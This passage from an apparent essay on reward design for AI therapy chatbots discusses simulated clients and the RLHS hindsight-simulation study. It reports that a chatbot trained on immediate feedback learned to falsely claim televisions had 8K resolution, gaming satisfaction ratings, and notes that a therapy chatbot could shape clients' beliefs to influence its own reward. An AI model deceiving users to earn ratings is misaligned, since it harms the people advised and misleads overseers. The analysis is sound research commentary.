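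If the clients are simulated, the reward is only as good as the simulation of how people change. Language models are trained on many stories in which a kind and articulate helper makes things better, so simulated clients may recover because that is how such stories usually end. TherapyGym trained a model on conversations with simulated patients, but rewarded therapeutic skill instead of the patients' recovery.

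Simulated clients have already been unreliable within single conversations and replies, both in how openly they discussed suicidal thoughts and how strongly they favoured a trained model. Recovery over months is surely harder to simulate. Steenstra writes that the field still needs robust simulation methods for judging the quality and risks of AI psychotherapy.

A fair test would give the simulator the early sessions of real therapies that have already ended and check whether it predicts which clients got worse. Overall accuracy would be the wrong measure, as it was for therapists' own predictions, because so few clients get worse.

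### Judging after seeing the consequences

Developers can also simulate the consequences of advice and have a rater judge those, instead of simulating the rater's judgement. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They argue that a rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort this prediction. A model can therefore earn high ratings by making people too optimistic.

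In their main experiment, a customer is shopping for something, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the full specifications. Training has four steps.

1. The customer, played by a language model, talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. A simulator reveals what follows, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
3. The customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
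4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

For comparison, the researchers trained another chatbot on choices that the simulated customer made before learning the result. This chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. During training, its satisfaction ratings rose while customers' actual benefit fell. The researchers saw the same pattern with advice about restaurants and university courses.

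They then had 200 real people use the two shopping chatbots:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish between the two chatbots, even though one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A language model supplied all the feedback in training, yet the benefit carried over to real people.

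A clinician could judge V in the same way. In one simulated sequel, the client blocks the sister's number and learns in the spring that the sister had been in hospital. In another, the sister has bullied the client for twenty years and the client is relieved to be free of her. One reason the psychiatrists gave for their disagreement was that each imagined a different client, which raters would no longer do.

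Someone still has to decide how often each sequel occurs in the simulation. The product data list a television's resolution, but there is no comparable data on why sisters stop calling. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator does not reward the chatbot for deceiving, because the simulated result does not depend on what the chatbot claimed. But if the simulated families nearly always reconcile, training will favour Q for every client, including those whose sisters are cruel.

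The protection is also weaker in therapy. A customer's beliefs don't affect whether a television has 8K resolution, but how a client feels in six months depends partly on what the conversation has led them to believe. A simulator therefore has to take the conversation into account to predict the client's PHQ-9 score, which lets the chatbot influence its own reward again. For example, a client whom V has convinced that the sister never cared may report feeling fine for years.

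Raters who see the consequences of a reply must also be able to record how large those consequences are. If they only pick the better reply, then in most comparisons they will still choose one that helps most clients slightly and harms a few badly.
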